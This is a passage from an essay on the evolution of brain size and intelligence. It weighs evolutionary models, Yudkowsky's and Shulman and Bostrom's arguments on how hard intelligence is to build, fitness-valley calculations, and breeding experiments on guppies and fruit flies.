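Comparisons between species cannot easily separate these causes. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) instead uses a mathematical model of one female's growth. Her brain, reproductive tissue and other tissue share a limited amount of energy for growth at each age. Reproductive tissue produces offspring. Brain tissue lets her learn and remember skills, which determine how much energy she can obtain. Other tissue has no special function, but it takes little energy to maintain, and a bigger body has more energy available. The model then calculates the growth schedule that evolution would lead to.

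In González-Forero and Gardner's model, a female uses her skills to meet four kinds of challenge. They varied the proportions of these challenges until the model produced an adult with brain and body sizes close to those of a modern woman. The best match had a brain of 1.28 kilograms, compared with an observed average of 1.31 kilograms.

| Challenge | Example | Share in the best match | Effect of a larger share on brain size |
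|---|---|---|---|
| Ecological | finding or processing food alone | 60% | larger |
| Cooperative | finding food with a partner | 30% | smaller |
| Between groups | two partners against two others | 10% | usually smaller |
| Between individuals | outwitting another for food | about 0% | larger or smaller, depending on how skill pays |

These percentages describe how often the female in the model faces each kind of challenge, 60 per cent ecological and 30 per cent cooperative, not how much each contributed to the human brain. Cooperation makes brains smaller in the model, because she can rely on her partner's skills and put less into her own. When she faces only ecological challenges, her brain and body reach the size of a Neanderthal's. Her partner is always her own age, so the effect of cooperation does not contradict the idea that help with raising children allowed larger brains. The model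 produces a human-sized brain only with a lot of care from mothers or others.

Competition is a poor driver of brain growth because rivals improve too. McElreath (2018) points out in *Sizing up human brain evolution* that a competitor may match every gain in skill, whereas a food source does not get cleverer as its consumers do. In some runs of the model, competition set off an arms race in brain size that later collapsed, because large-brained rivals made energy so hard to get that individuals did better by breeding early.

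Every animal has to find food, so ecological challenges alone cannot explain why humans are unusual. González-Forero and Gardner's model produced human-sized brains only when extra skill kept bringing in substantially more energy, even for a female who was already highly skilled. They suggest that culture made this possible, but they did not model culture, and McElreath calls the connection speculative. He adds that some of the predicted sizes depend on details such as how skill translates into reproductive success, and that a model of humans has no clear implications for other species.

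The model's close match to adult brain and body size is weaker evidence than it appears. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles explain that 13 of the model's 26 parameters come from measurements. Three others set the mix of challenges, and the researchers chose those three to fit adult brain size and adult body size. The predictions they did not fit are more informative. The model gets the length of childhood and adolescence about right, but it is less accurate about how the brain grows in early childhood.

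### Growth as a by-product

*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) extended the model to follow the course of evolution as well as its end point. The simulation starts with females that have the brain and body size of an australopithecine and exposes them to the conditions under which the model best matched modern humans. After an immediate jump in size, the adult brain evolves from about 0.6 to 1.3 kilograms and the body from about 30 to 50 kilograms.

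In this version, fitness depends only on how many mature follicles, the ovarian sacs that release eggs, a female has at each age. Every female has the same chance of surviving each year, and neither brain size nor skill enters the formula for fitness. The brain grows because genetic changes that enlarge it also increase the number of follicles later in life. If González-Forero sets this genetic correlation to zero, brain size does not evolve. A challenging environment and possibly culture matter because they create the correlation.

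González-Forero and Gómez-Robles therefore call the human brain a "spandrel" in the model, a term that Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed from architecture for a by-product of selection for something else. A larger brain in the model still brings what most people would call a benefit, because it holds more skill, skill brings in energy, and energy can build follicles. It counts as a by-product only because selection acts on it indirectly. By the same standard, a hawk's eyesight would be a by-product in any model that measured fitness by counting eggs. The absence of direct selection is also an assumption of the model rather than a finding about hominins. KLI, a research institute in Austria, notes that confirming the result would at least require comparison with models in which selection favours cognition.

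More importantly, what González-Forero calls total selection, which includes a trait's indirect effects on fitness, favoured larger brains early on but slightly favoured smaller ones by the time brains reached modern human size. Brains did not shrink to the best size, because genes in the model control how much effort goes into growing each tissue at each age, and no available change in that effort would have improved fitness. Ancestral body size also mattered, since under the same conditions the descendants of small-bodied ancestors lost their brains almost entirely.

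The model shows how a trait can grow past the point where more of it is useful. Selection acts on all the effects of a genetic change together, so changes that enlarge the trait can spread because they help in other ways. This undermines the common assumption among biologists that if a trait with drawbacks grew, the growth must have been worth having. The assumption is safer for the whole increase from ape-sized to human-sized brains than for the last part of it.

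The model matches the fossils unevenly, which limits how far this applies to real hominins. The course it predicts for *Homo sapiens* is fairly realistic. However, its Neanderthals reach full brain size much earlier than the fossils indicate, and its *Homo habilis* brain swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before settling. González-Forero says that the work illustrates why the human brain could have evolved but has not established why it did.

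### Yudkowsky's argument from energy

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI, asked how much a machine that improved its own intelligence would gain from each improvement. He used the growth of the brain in human evolution as evidence.

The body divides its energy among the brain, the immune system and everything else. If a little more energy would increase fitness more in the immune system than in the brain, selection will favour moving it there. Each further addition to the immune system does less good, so in a species near equilibrium, the marginal fitness returns on different uses of energy should be roughly equal.

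Suppose a mutation lets the human brain do the same work with 19 per cent of the body's energy instead of 20. The species could keep the same abilities and use the saved energy elsewhere. Selection should favour this if extra thinking has little value, as for a hunter who can already outwit every deer, or if extra neurons add little to thinking. Yudkowsky believes that most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies in better mental algorithms, which would mean that hominins had many such gains in efficiency. Yet their brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He concludes that the improvements raised the marginal return on brain tissue, much as more efficient lighting can lead people to spend more on light in total, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

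That return has two parts. The cognitive return on brain size is how much better an animal thinks with a larger brain, and the fitness return on cognition is how many more descendants it leaves by thinking better. One can be large while the other is small. Yudkowsky's example is John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, who had only one child. If either return had been close to zero, a larger brain would not have increased fitness overall, so both must have been significant while selection was enlarging the brain. But we can't infer from the brain's growth how large either return was.

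### Cheaper energy and higher returns

A simple calculation shows what the argument leaves out. Let B be the energy an animal spends on its brain, e the amount of thinking the brain does per unit of energy, and c the fitness lost by taking one unit from the rest of the body. Suppose that an animal already doing an amount of thinking Q gains k × Q^(−h) in fitness from a little more. A larger k means that thinking is more valuable, and a larger h means that its value falls faster as the animal does more of it. Selection then favours a larger brain until the last unit of energy gains as much fitness as it loses, which happens when

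B = (k/c)^(1/h) × e^((1−h)/h)

| Change | Brain's energy use if returns fall slowly (h = 0.5) | Brain's energy use if returns fall quickly (h = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| The brain becomes twice as efficient (e doubles) | 2 times as much | 0.7 times as much |
| Thinking becomes twice as valuable (k doubles) | 4 times as much | 1.4 times as much |
| Diverting energy costs half as much fitness (c halves) | 4 times as much | 1.4 times as much |

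Yudkowsky is right that greater efficiency enlarges the brain only if returns fall slowly. But if diverting energy to the brain reduces fitness less than it used to, the brain grows whether returns fall slowly or quickly, even if its design doesn't improve and thinking becomes no more valuable. When c, the fitness lost per unit of energy diverted, halves, the brain grows until the last unit of energy it uses adds half as much fitness as before.

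Since k and c appear in the formula only as a ratio, a larger brain could mean either that thinking became more valuable or that energy became easier to get, and there is good evidence that hominins' food supply improved. Yudkowsky might reply that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an ape's brain had been enough to produce human intelligence, it would not have taken millions of years. But it could have taken that long if each increase had to wait for a better diet or more help with children. The growth of the brain still implies that extra brain tissue kept bringing some benefit up to nearly human size, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's.

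González-Forero's model weakens an earlier step in the argument. Yudkowsky assumes that selection can move energy between organs until the returns are equal, but in the model, development prevents this and the brain ends up slightly too large. Even so, larger brains raised fitness indirectly during much of the increase in size. If the model is right, the brain's final size is a poor guide to its marginal return, but most of the growth could still have been a net benefit to fitness.

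### Competition for mates

Sexual selection could have made the fitness return on cognition misleadingly high. If people prefer the cleverest available mate, someone only slightly cleverer than the rest may have many more children, even if the difference doesn't help them find food or avoid danger. Yudkowsky accepts that, to the extent this happened, brain growth is weaker evidence of how much a machine would gain from being slightly better at solving a scientific problem.

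*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* simulates a similar process, in which genes build brains that invent and learn strategies, and males use the strategies to compete for mates. Larger brains evolve rapidly even though they substantially reduce survival. Selection then favours ways to reduce this harm, such as postponing much of the brain's growth until after birth.

This is compatible with González-Forero and Gardner's finding that competition between individuals did not produce human-sized brains, because their model contains only females, who compete for energy, and so does not test competition for mates. The simulation shows that competition for mates could drive brain growth, not that it did. Women also have large brains, which competition between males can explain only through genes that both sexes share.

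### Why human brains have shrunk

Human brains should have kept growing if larger ones had kept bringing large benefits. Because they stopped, Yudkowsky infers that there has been no strong selection for larger brains in recent human evolution. He considered whether childbirth had set the limit, since a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, but some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived giving birth to them. Neanderthals may also have had larger brains than modern humans, and González-Forero and Gómez-Robles give volumes of 1,600 to 1,700 cubic centimetres for several late specimens.

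One reason may be that further increases in brain size added little cognitive ability. *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered* (2026) estimates that the differences in brain anatomy between Neanderthals and the modern humans of their time predict cognitive differences of no more than 0.14 standard deviations, well within the range among people today. Yudkowsky puts the correlation between brain size and IQ in living people at about 0.3 and notes that childhood nutrition or disease could affect both. These comparisons cover only a narrow range of brain sizes, so they do not show that the earlier increase from 450 cubic centimetres added equally little ability.

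Human brains have shrunk over the past 10,000 years. Hawks (2011), in *Selection for smaller brains in Holocene human evolution*, found that they shrank more than the decrease in people's height and weight would predict. Hawks concludes that selection must have acted on brain size itself or on something closely tied to it, perhaps because of poor nutrition or limits on how the brain develops. In the formula, worse diets would have raised c, the fitness lost by diverting energy to the brain.

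Other explanations also fit. *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* predicts that cognitive abilities decline once large brains bring less reproductive advantage. Yudkowsky suggests that brains may have become more efficient after returns had levelled off, so they could shrink without any loss of intelligence. González-Forero's model also produces a decrease in brain mass, but of only about 20 grams, and it begins around 180,000 years ago, which is far too early.

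Whichever is right, the shrinkage is hard to reconcile with marginal returns that were still rising. It also coincided with the invention of farming, cities and writing. By then, humans could come to know and do far more without larger brains, because so much of their knowledge came from other people.

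## The case that intelligence is hard to build

An elephant already bears most of the drawbacks described so far, since it feeds a very large brain, matures late and breeds slowly. If rearranging the same brain tissue would make it much cleverer, one might expect selection to favour the change, because the elephant is supporting the tissue anyway. Perhaps a cleverer elephant would gain little, or perhaps better arrangements are very hard to find.

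*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) describes an extreme version of this second view, called Hard Intelligence. On this hypothesis, workable algorithms for intelligence are rare, no smooth path of small improvements leads to human-level performance, and such a design evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. On the opposite hypothesis, Non-hard Intelligence, many simple algorithms are easy to discover, improvement is smooth from the first nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life reach that level.

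Shulman and Bostrom use Hard Intelligence, without endorsing it, to test whether human evolution shows that AI is feasible. Human existence alone can't settle the question, since people would find themselves on a planet where evolution had succeeded under either hypothesis. There is also a wide range of difficulty between the two hypotheses. If evolution succeeded on one planet in a million, intelligence would still be a very difficult design by most standards.

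### Three kinds of difficulty

Hard Intelligence combines two claims, that few designs for intelligence work and that evolution has difficulty reaching them. People who think intelligence was hard to evolve often add that it required many separate traits to be present together. Any of these three claims could be true without the others.

Nearly every way of wiring up billions of neurons would almost certainly produce no useful behaviour. But nearly every arrangement of cells is blind too, and eyes have evolved many times, because even a crude patch of light-sensitive cells is useful. Eric Baum, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite, very roughly estimated that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have existed on Earth, and argued that evolution can't have searched the possible genomes by brute force. If each of 10⁴⁰ creatures had tried a different sequence, they would have exhausted the possible sequences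 of only 66 DNA letters, far fewer than a typical gene contains. Evolution finds working organs because partial versions also work a little, so the scarcity of good designs is a serious obstacle only if half-working designs are scarce too. That would be a fact about intelligence itself, and it would make the search harder for engineers as well as for evolution.

A fitness valley is an obstacle only to some search methods. Evolution struggles to pass through versions that leave fewer descendants, but an engineer can build a bad prototype and keep working on it. Shulman and Bostrom expect engineers to notice and bypass many such traps. How much this helps depends on why the intermediate versions are unfit. If they are cleverer but use too much energy, an engineer who selects for intelligence alone has no valley to cross. If they are no cleverer than the version before them, the engineer sees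 no sign of progress either, and part of the difficulty lies in intelligence itself.

If intelligence needs many traits, its rarity depends partly on how often those traits occur together. Human-level intelligence may have required hands that can make things, language, learning from others and a childhood long enough to learn in. If one lineage in a hundred has each of these, and they occur independently, only one lineage in 100 million would have all four. But if a lineage with the first trait has an even chance of each of the other three, one lineage in 800 would have all four.

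*How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* reports an argument by the linguist Derek Bickerton that gives some reason to expect such links. In the roughly six million years since human ancestors split from chimpanzees, he thought, it would be remarkable enough for them to evolve one trait found nowhere else, and very unlikely that they evolved two independently. A theory of language should therefore also explain why people cooperate so readily with non-relatives. A machine needs neither hands nor a childhood, so much of this difficulty applies only to animals. Language and learning from others are harder to set aside, because humans accumulate knowledge through them.

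### A fitness valley in numbers

*The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations* describes a simple case in which a population can adapt in two ways. It can acquire a single mutation that gives a small immediate benefit. Or it can cross a fitness valley, where one mutation is harmful alone, but a second mutation arising in a carrier of the first makes the combination more beneficial than the single mutation.

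The values used earlier give an idea of the waiting times. There are N = 100,000 births per generation, each mutation has a chance U = 10⁻⁵ of arising in any one birth, and the finished design raises fitness by 1 per cent (s = 0.01). Suppose that the first mutation alone lowers fitness by 5 per cent (δ = 0.05). On average, one newborn per generation carries it. The carrier's line shrinks by 5 per cent each generation, so before dying out it includes an average of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/δ = 20 animals. Each of the 20 has a chance U of acquiring the second mutation, and an animal with both has the usual chance, 2s, of founding a line that spreads:

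rate ≈ N × U × (U ÷ δ) × 2s

This comes to four successes per million generations. The table compares this route with others that end in an equally good design.

| Route to the finished design | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| Two helpful steps, each adding 0.5% | 200 generations |
| One intermediate version, 5% less fit than the original | 250,000 generations |
| One intermediate version, 50% less fit | 2.5 million generations |
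| Two intermediate versions in a row, each 5% less fit than the original | 1.25 billion generations |

A valley's width matters more than its depth. Making the intermediate version ten times as harmful multiplies the wait by ten, but adding a second harmful version multiplies it by 5,000. These figures exclude the time a successful design takes to spread. They are also calculated for offspring that inherit the mutations together, whereas sexual reproduction can separate the mutations and make the valley harder to cross.

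Large-brained animals tend to have small populations and breed slowly, which also makes it harder for them to evolve a better brain. An insect population with a billion births per generation would cross the 5 per cent valley in about 25 generations. An ape population with 10,000 births per generation would need 2.5 million generations, or 50 million years at 20 years per generation.

According to *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010), fitter intermediate versions usually shorten the wait for a population to cross a valley, but they lengthen it again when they are almost as fit as the finished design, presumably because selection then barely favours the last step. *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment* (2025) finds that crossings are very rare but quick when they happen. A valley could therefore produce a long period without progress and then a sudden advance,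 although a sudden improvement in the food supply could produce the same pattern.

Populations can also get past a mutation that is harmful on its own but needed for a later adaptation. *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution* models cells that can switch to an alternative form in which that mutation does no harm. In the model, switching can shorten the wait for the adaptation by many orders of magnitude, even if the alternative form is less fit than the original.

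### Why animals have no wheels

Engineers find wheels easy to make, but no animal travels on them. A few animals roll their whole bodies, including the larvae of one beach-dwelling tiger beetle, which the wind blows along, but a true wheel has to turn freely on a body that stays still. *A new class of biological ion-driven rotary molecular motors with 5:2 symmetry* points out that such a wheel would have to be physically separate from the rest of the animal, making it hard to supply with nutrients. An incomplete wheel would probably also be useless, and the biologist Richard Dawkins has suggested that evolution may be unable to produce wheels because the intermediate stages would be too disadvantageous.

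Wheels would also do most animals little good. *Wind-Powered Wheel Locomotion, Initiated by Leaping Somersaults* explains that wheels lose most of their efficiency on anything but smooth, hard ground, can clear only the lowest obstacles and are hard to manoeuvre. So the absence of wheels, like the rarity of intelligence, can be explained by low payoff as well as by difficult design.

Rotating parts are practical at the scale of a bacterium because nutrients can diffuse across the gap between the part and the body, and a swimmer needs no road. Many bacteria swim using a rotating motor. *How Did the Archaellum Get Its Rotation?* reports that they are thought to have evolved it by reusing channels in the cell membrane that already rotated. Evolution can avoid a fitness valley, where the intermediate stages would be less fit, when the parts of a new device are already useful for something else.

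Human inventors may have taken small steps too. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* proposes that wheels developed gradually from rollers in mines, where it hardly mattered that an early version could not turn corners. Knowing the design also did not guarantee its use. People in ancient Mexico made wheeled figurines, but people there did not use wheels for transport until Europeans arrived, perhaps because they had no animals to pull carts.

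The wheel shows that engineers can find a design easy even though evolution almost never produced it, but it doesn't show that intelligence is such a design. The principle of a wheel is obvious to anyone who sees one turn, while the principles behind human thought are still unclear after more than a century of brain research.

### Large brains without human abilities

Elephants and large whales show that brain mass alone does not produce human-level intelligence. But they may lack enough cortical neurons rather than a good way of connecting them, since elephants and minke whales have far fewer than humans. Researchers have estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has more neurons than humans, but the estimate for the minke whale was recently revised downward, which is a reason to doubt high figures for whales.

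In *An energy costly architecture of neuromodulators for human brain evolution and cognition*, Castrillon, Epp and colleagues (2023) looked for something other than brain size that might explain human cognition. They scanned 30 healthy people at rest, most of them twice, using PET to measure how much glucose each part of the cortex consumed. At the same time, they used MRI to measure functional connectivity, which is how closely activity in one part of the cortex rises and falls with activity elsewhere in it.

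Better-connected areas used more glucose. Castrillon and colleagues fitted a straight line to this relationship in each brain and measured how much more or less glucose each area used than its connections predicted. They call this difference the energetic cost of signalling. It was up to 67 per cent higher in fronto-parietal networks, which support planning and attention, than in networks for sensation and movement.

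Castrillon and colleagues then compared the results with a map of how much larger each cortical area is in humans than in chimpanzees. Areas with a greater size difference tended to use more energy for signalling, but the correlation was only 0.30, so the size difference accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. The correlation was barely statistically significant after correcting for the similarity of neighbouring areas. Using other researchers' data on gene activity and receptors, they also linked the areas with high signalling energy to neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, which slowly adjust how readily circuits respond. They suggest that human cognition may have emerged from the development of these slow-acting circuits as well as from a larger brain.

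A commentary in The Conversation infers from the study by Castrillon and colleagues that an animal can have a large brain without the "right" circuitry for human-level cognition. That may be true, but the study is weak evidence for it. The 67 per cent figure comes from comparing parts of the human cortex with one another. Castrillon and colleagues did not measure the energy used for signalling in chimpanzees, elephants or any other animal, so their results cannot show that human circuitry is unusual.

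How energy use varies across the human brain is also uncertain. In *Network-specific metabolic cost of functional connectivity in the human brain*, Tüchler, Falb and colleagues (2026) used three datasets to measure how much glucose use changed with connectivity in each brain network. The change was largest in the default mode network, which is most active when people are not attending to an outside task. It was intermediate in the network for movement and touch, and smallest in the fronto-temporal network. Castrillon and colleagues used a different measure, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But they do not support a simple rule that more advanced thinking uses more energy per connection.

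Wiring that needs a lot of energy would fit the low-payoff explanation at least as well as the difficult-design one. The Conversation's commentary concludes that these extra demands help explain why large brains are so rare. *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* similarly proposes that the human association cortex, which combines information from different senses, outgrew the oxygen supply from its blood vessels and came to rely partly on using glucose without oxygen. If better circuits need more energy, an elephant could not become much cleverer without using more of it, which weakens the argument that its existing brain tissue should have improved.

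One of Castrillon and colleagues' own results limits this reply. They found that the human brain as a whole used about as much glucose as expected for its volume, based on data from ten mammal species including humans. Any extra energy use in the frontal and parietal areas was too small, or too nearly offset by lower use elsewhere, to raise the total noticeably above that level. The brain clearly needs a lot of energy because of its size, but there is little sign that its particular wiring adds much to that need.

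Arold's point that the human brain looks like an enlarged primate brain also counts against the design-difficulty explanation. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* notes that the human brain's abilities arose quickly, apparently from few genetic differences. If an ape's brain mostly had to grow to become a human one, the change didn't require a rare design.

However, the primate brain may itself be the rare design. Shulman and Bostrom describe how a lineage could reach a dead end early if only some kinds of nervous system can develop into human-level intelligence, and whichever kind evolves first takes over the available niches. On most planets, evolution could then produce capable animals quickly but never reach human-level intelligence. Later brain designs could have similar limits. Primates fit far more neurons into a given mass of cortex than elephants do, so enlarging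 an elephant's brain might never achieve what enlarging an ape's did.

### Language as a discontinuity

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described a handful of events that changed how living things store and pass on information, such as the origin of sexual reproduction. The last was the origin of human language. In *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, Miles takes this to mean that human-level intelligence was a discontinuity, not a point on a scale of primate cleverness, and calls it a one-in-a-billion event.

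*Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* confirms that human societies with language are still on Szathmáry's latest list of major evolutionary transitions. But events are listed for what they changed, so being on the list doesn't show that an event was improbable. Miles's figure comes from counting species, so it only restates that human-level intelligence is rare and doesn't explain why.

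*Transitions in cognitive evolution* makes a better case that abilities can arrive in jumps. It proposes five major transitions in which a change in how a nervous system computes made new kinds of learning possible. On this account, most of these changes began as more efficient ways of doing what the animal already did, so the new abilities could be a sharp break with the past even if every step towards them was useful. The proposal is speculative because brains don't fossilise.

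The most abrupt account of the origin of language, associated with the linguist Noam Chomsky, holds that a single mutation gave humans Merge, the operation that combines words and phrases into larger units. *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language* calculates how likely this was in a population with an effective size of no more than about 15,000. A mutation with a huge advantage is much more likely to spread if it occurs, but much less likely to occur than several mutations with smaller effects. A mutation that adds 1 per cent to fitness already spreads one time in fifty, so even a mutation that was certain to spread would be only fifty times as likely to do so. The most likely history is a medium number of mutations, each with a medium effect.

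Each of those mutations still had to help its carriers, and it is not obvious how the early ones did. Wild chimpanzees have about three dozen calls, each with its own meaning. English has about three dozen speech sounds that mean nothing until speakers combine them. Scientific American's *The Emergence of Intelligence* describes the change from one system to the other as unexplained. The change could well have involved a fitness valley, since meaningless sounds are no use without a way of combining them. Another problem, raised in *The Social Origin of the Concept of Truth*, is that sharing valuable information mainly benefits the listener. If so, being a slightly better speaker may not have increased an individual's fitness, even if better speech was easy to evolve.

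*The Emergence of Intelligence* suggests that language developed from brain circuits for throwing and hammering. A throw is too fast to correct midway, so the brain has to plan the whole sequence of movements in advance. When the distance to the target doubles, the interval in which the hand must let go becomes eight times shorter. Averaging the signals of many neurons reduces timing errors only in proportion to the square root of their number, so a reliable throw at twice the distance needs 64 times as many neurons. Each improvement would have brought in more meat, and the same circuits could later have put sounds and words in order.

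Some evidence from stroke patients fits this idea. People who have trouble with language after a stroke on the left side of the brain often have trouble with unfamiliar sequences of hand and arm movements too, although a stroke can damage two separate neighbouring systems. If the proposal is right, other apes may lack language partly because accurate throwing was never worth much to them, and the low payoff from throwing would help explain why language looks hard to evolve.

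## How fast brains and learning change under selection

Breeders can give intelligence a fitness benefit by choosing the more intelligent animals to reproduce. If intelligence then increased quickly, that would suggest it has little fitness benefit in the wild, while a weak response would suggest a shortage of usable genetic variants. Kawecki uses this reasoning in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* to interpret experiments on fruit flies.

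A standard equation gives the expected result of one generation of breeding:

R = h² × S

S is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average, and R is how far their offspring exceed it. The heritability, h², is the share of the parents' advantage that they pass on. If a population has no usable variation, h² is zero and even the strictest selection produces no change. A few generations of breeding mostly sort variants that the population already has, so a high h² does not show that helpful new mutations are common.

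### Guppies bred for larger brains

The guppies that developed smaller guts and had fewer young come from an experiment on the descendants of wild fish from Trinidad. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) describe the method in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning*. They set up three separate populations of 75 breeding pairs. They had to kill the fish to weigh their brains, so they first let each pair produce at least two broods. They then compared the parents' brain weights with the weight expected for their body length. In each population, the young of the 15 pairs with the largest relative brains founded one line, and the young of the 15 pairs with the smallest founded another. The researchers repeated the selection in each generation.

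After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9 per cent in relative brain size but did not differ in body size. Heritability in males was 0.45, so parents whose brains were 10 per cent larger than average would have had sons with brains about 4.5 per cent larger than average. Brain size clearly had plenty of heritable variation for selection to act on.

The response may have slowed later. The gap was 13.8 per cent in a sample of third-generation males. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports 13.6 per cent in the fourth generation and about 12.5 per cent in the fifth, but *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* (Boussard, Buechel and colleagues, 2020) reports 15.4 per cent in the fifth. Because the samples differ, these figures can't show whether the lines were approaching a limit, but they don't show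 the early pace continuing either.

Fish with larger brains learned better in some tests. *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) describes a test in which guppies found food beside a card with either two or four symbols on it. When the researchers showed the cards without food, large-brained females did better than small-brained ones at swimming to the right card, but males showed no such difference.

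The biologists Healy and Rowe doubted that this was a difference in learning. They suggested that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during training, or that the large-brained ones might have been hungrier because their brains used more energy. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no other food during the experiment, so all of them must have eaten, and that large-brained females were no keener to eat in a separate test. This answers the point about hunger, but inferring a general ability from one task is still risky, so the later tests matter more than the reply.

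In one of them, 36 males swam through a maze with two dead ends, once a day for two weeks, to reach a female. Large-brained and small-brained males took about the same time on the first day, but over the last three days the large-brained males averaged 47 seconds and the small-brained males 86. Both groups left the starting compartment equally quickly, and earlier tests had found no difference in swimming speed, so the large-brained males had probably learned the route better.

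The table compares the large-brained lines with the small-brained ones.

| Trait | Large-brained lines |
|---|---|
| Learning to tell two symbols from four | better in females, no different in males |
| Finding a mate in a maze after practice | faster (tested in males) |
| Survival under threat from predators | better in females, no different in males |
| Gut | smaller |
| Number of offspring | lower |
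| Growth of the young | slower |
| Innate immune response | weaker |
| Average lifespan in captivity | 1,044 days, against 1,274 |

The lifespans come from *Large brains, short life* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm, 2019). Each fish lived alone in a tank with almost as much food as it could eat, and the small-brained fish lived 22 per cent longer. The guppies had no predators to outwit and no need to search for food, so the experiment measured what a larger brain takes from the rest of the body but not how it might help a fish survive. The large-brained fish did not eat more or digest their food more efficiently. They seem to have met the brain's energy needs by using less energy for other things, one of the two options under the expensive brain hypothesis.

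*Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* reports on wild guppy populations that researchers had moved from streams with many predators to streams with few. Relative brain size did not change in some populations and rose by as much as 12.5 per cent in others. According to the paper, these uneven results suggest that the difference in predation put only weak selection on brain size. By contrast, the result on predators from *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* suggests that dangerous streams should favour larger brains.

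Most of the laboratory evidence comes from the same six lines of guppies, so tests on them are not independent of one another. Leslie Aiello, who helped propose the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see similar work on mammals such as mice. At least the gain in learning has also been found in mice. Boussard and colleagues cite an experiment in which mice bred for larger brains outperformed small-brained mice at reversing a learned association.

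Researchers in Stockholm have also bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest of it. *Brain morphology correlates of learning and cognitive flexibility in a fish species* found no difference between the lines in telencephalon size or cognitive performance in third-generation females. Third-generation males differed in telencephalon size, and those with larger ones showed more self-control. By the fourth generation, telencephalon size differed in both sexes, and after five generations the gap was about 10 per cent. Shoals from the large-telencephalon lines made faster decisions under predator threat, according to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*. But *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* found no effect on how the fish moved together.

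Selection can also change the proportions of a brain without enlarging it. *Evolution of schooling drives changes in neuroanatomy and motion characteristics* examined female guppies from lines bred to swim in closer alignment with their companions. Their brains were no larger than those of control fish, but the thalamus, which relays signals between brain regions, was about 7 per cent larger, and part of the region that processes vision was about 4 per cent larger. Guppies evidently have heritable variation in brain proportions as well as brain size.

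### Fruit flies bred to learn

Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies for learning ability. In each generation they offered the flies two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, a bitter substance that flies can taste but not smell. The researchers then replaced both with fresh, quinine-free jellies and bred the next generation only from eggs that flies laid after the switch on the fruit that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which fruit had been bitter therefore had more descendants. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for either fruit would not have helped.

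This regime is closer to natural selection than picking the best learners. A fly could also have gained by laying more eggs on both jellies, and a variant that improved memory but greatly reduced egg-laying would not have spread.

At the start, the flies showed no detectable learning in this test. From about the fifteenth generation, the selected populations consistently avoided the fruit that had been bitter, and within two dozen generations, or about a year, all of them had evolved a strong response. The selected flies also did better than the controls in a different test, in which flies smelled an odour while a machine shook them violently, and later chose between that odour and a harmless one. After repeated training, the selected flies still remembered more than the controls a day later.

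Kawecki describes other successes, including one in which male flies became better at learning to recognise unreceptive females after 21 generations in which the sexes spent longer together. But an attempt to breed flies that were better at avoiding an odour associated with shaking produced no improvement. This is puzzling because the flies selected with quinine had improved at the same kind of task, so suitable variants must exist in the species, though perhaps not in the population that failed to improve.

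The selected flies also had shorter lives than controls, by 15 per cent in females and 10 per cent in males. Kawecki thinks this hardly matters in nature, where few flies live long enough to grow old, and that competition between larvae matters much more. To measure that competition, Mery and Kawecki put selected or control larvae in a vial with larvae of a white-eyed strain and too little food for even half of them to survive. Control flies made up about 80 per cent of the survivors in their vials, but selected flies only about 55 per cent in theirs. Crosses between the populations ruled out inbreeding as the explanation. With plenty of food, the selected larvae survived as well as the controls.

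The trade-off also works in the other direction. Flies that evolved to develop on very poor food became worse at learning, and so did flies bred for long lives. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that the long-lived flies' learning ability was almost 40 per cent lower early in life, although the difference disappeared with age. A chance defect in one set of selected lines would not produce a trade-off in both directions. However, two experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to the parasitic wasps that attack fly larvae.

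The drawbacks of fast learning are less clear in parasitic wasps. *What are the costs of learning?* compared wasps bred for fast learning with unselected wasps and found no difference in lifespan, fat or number of offspring. But after selection stopped, the selected wasps' learning gradually fell back towards its original level. Fast learners presumably left slightly fewer descendants, in a way the measurements did not detect.

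If better learning had no drawbacks, selection in the wild should have used up this variation long ago. Its persistence is the strongest experimental support for the low-payoff explanation, at least for modest improvements in learning. But the variation could also persist for other reasons. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* points out that an ability can vary genetically and still respond poorly to selection if it depends on particular combinations of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up. Crosses between the fly lines suggested that such combinations contribute substantially to learning. Selection may therefore have difficulty producing better learners even when a population already has the necessary genes.

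### Genes that enlarge the cortex

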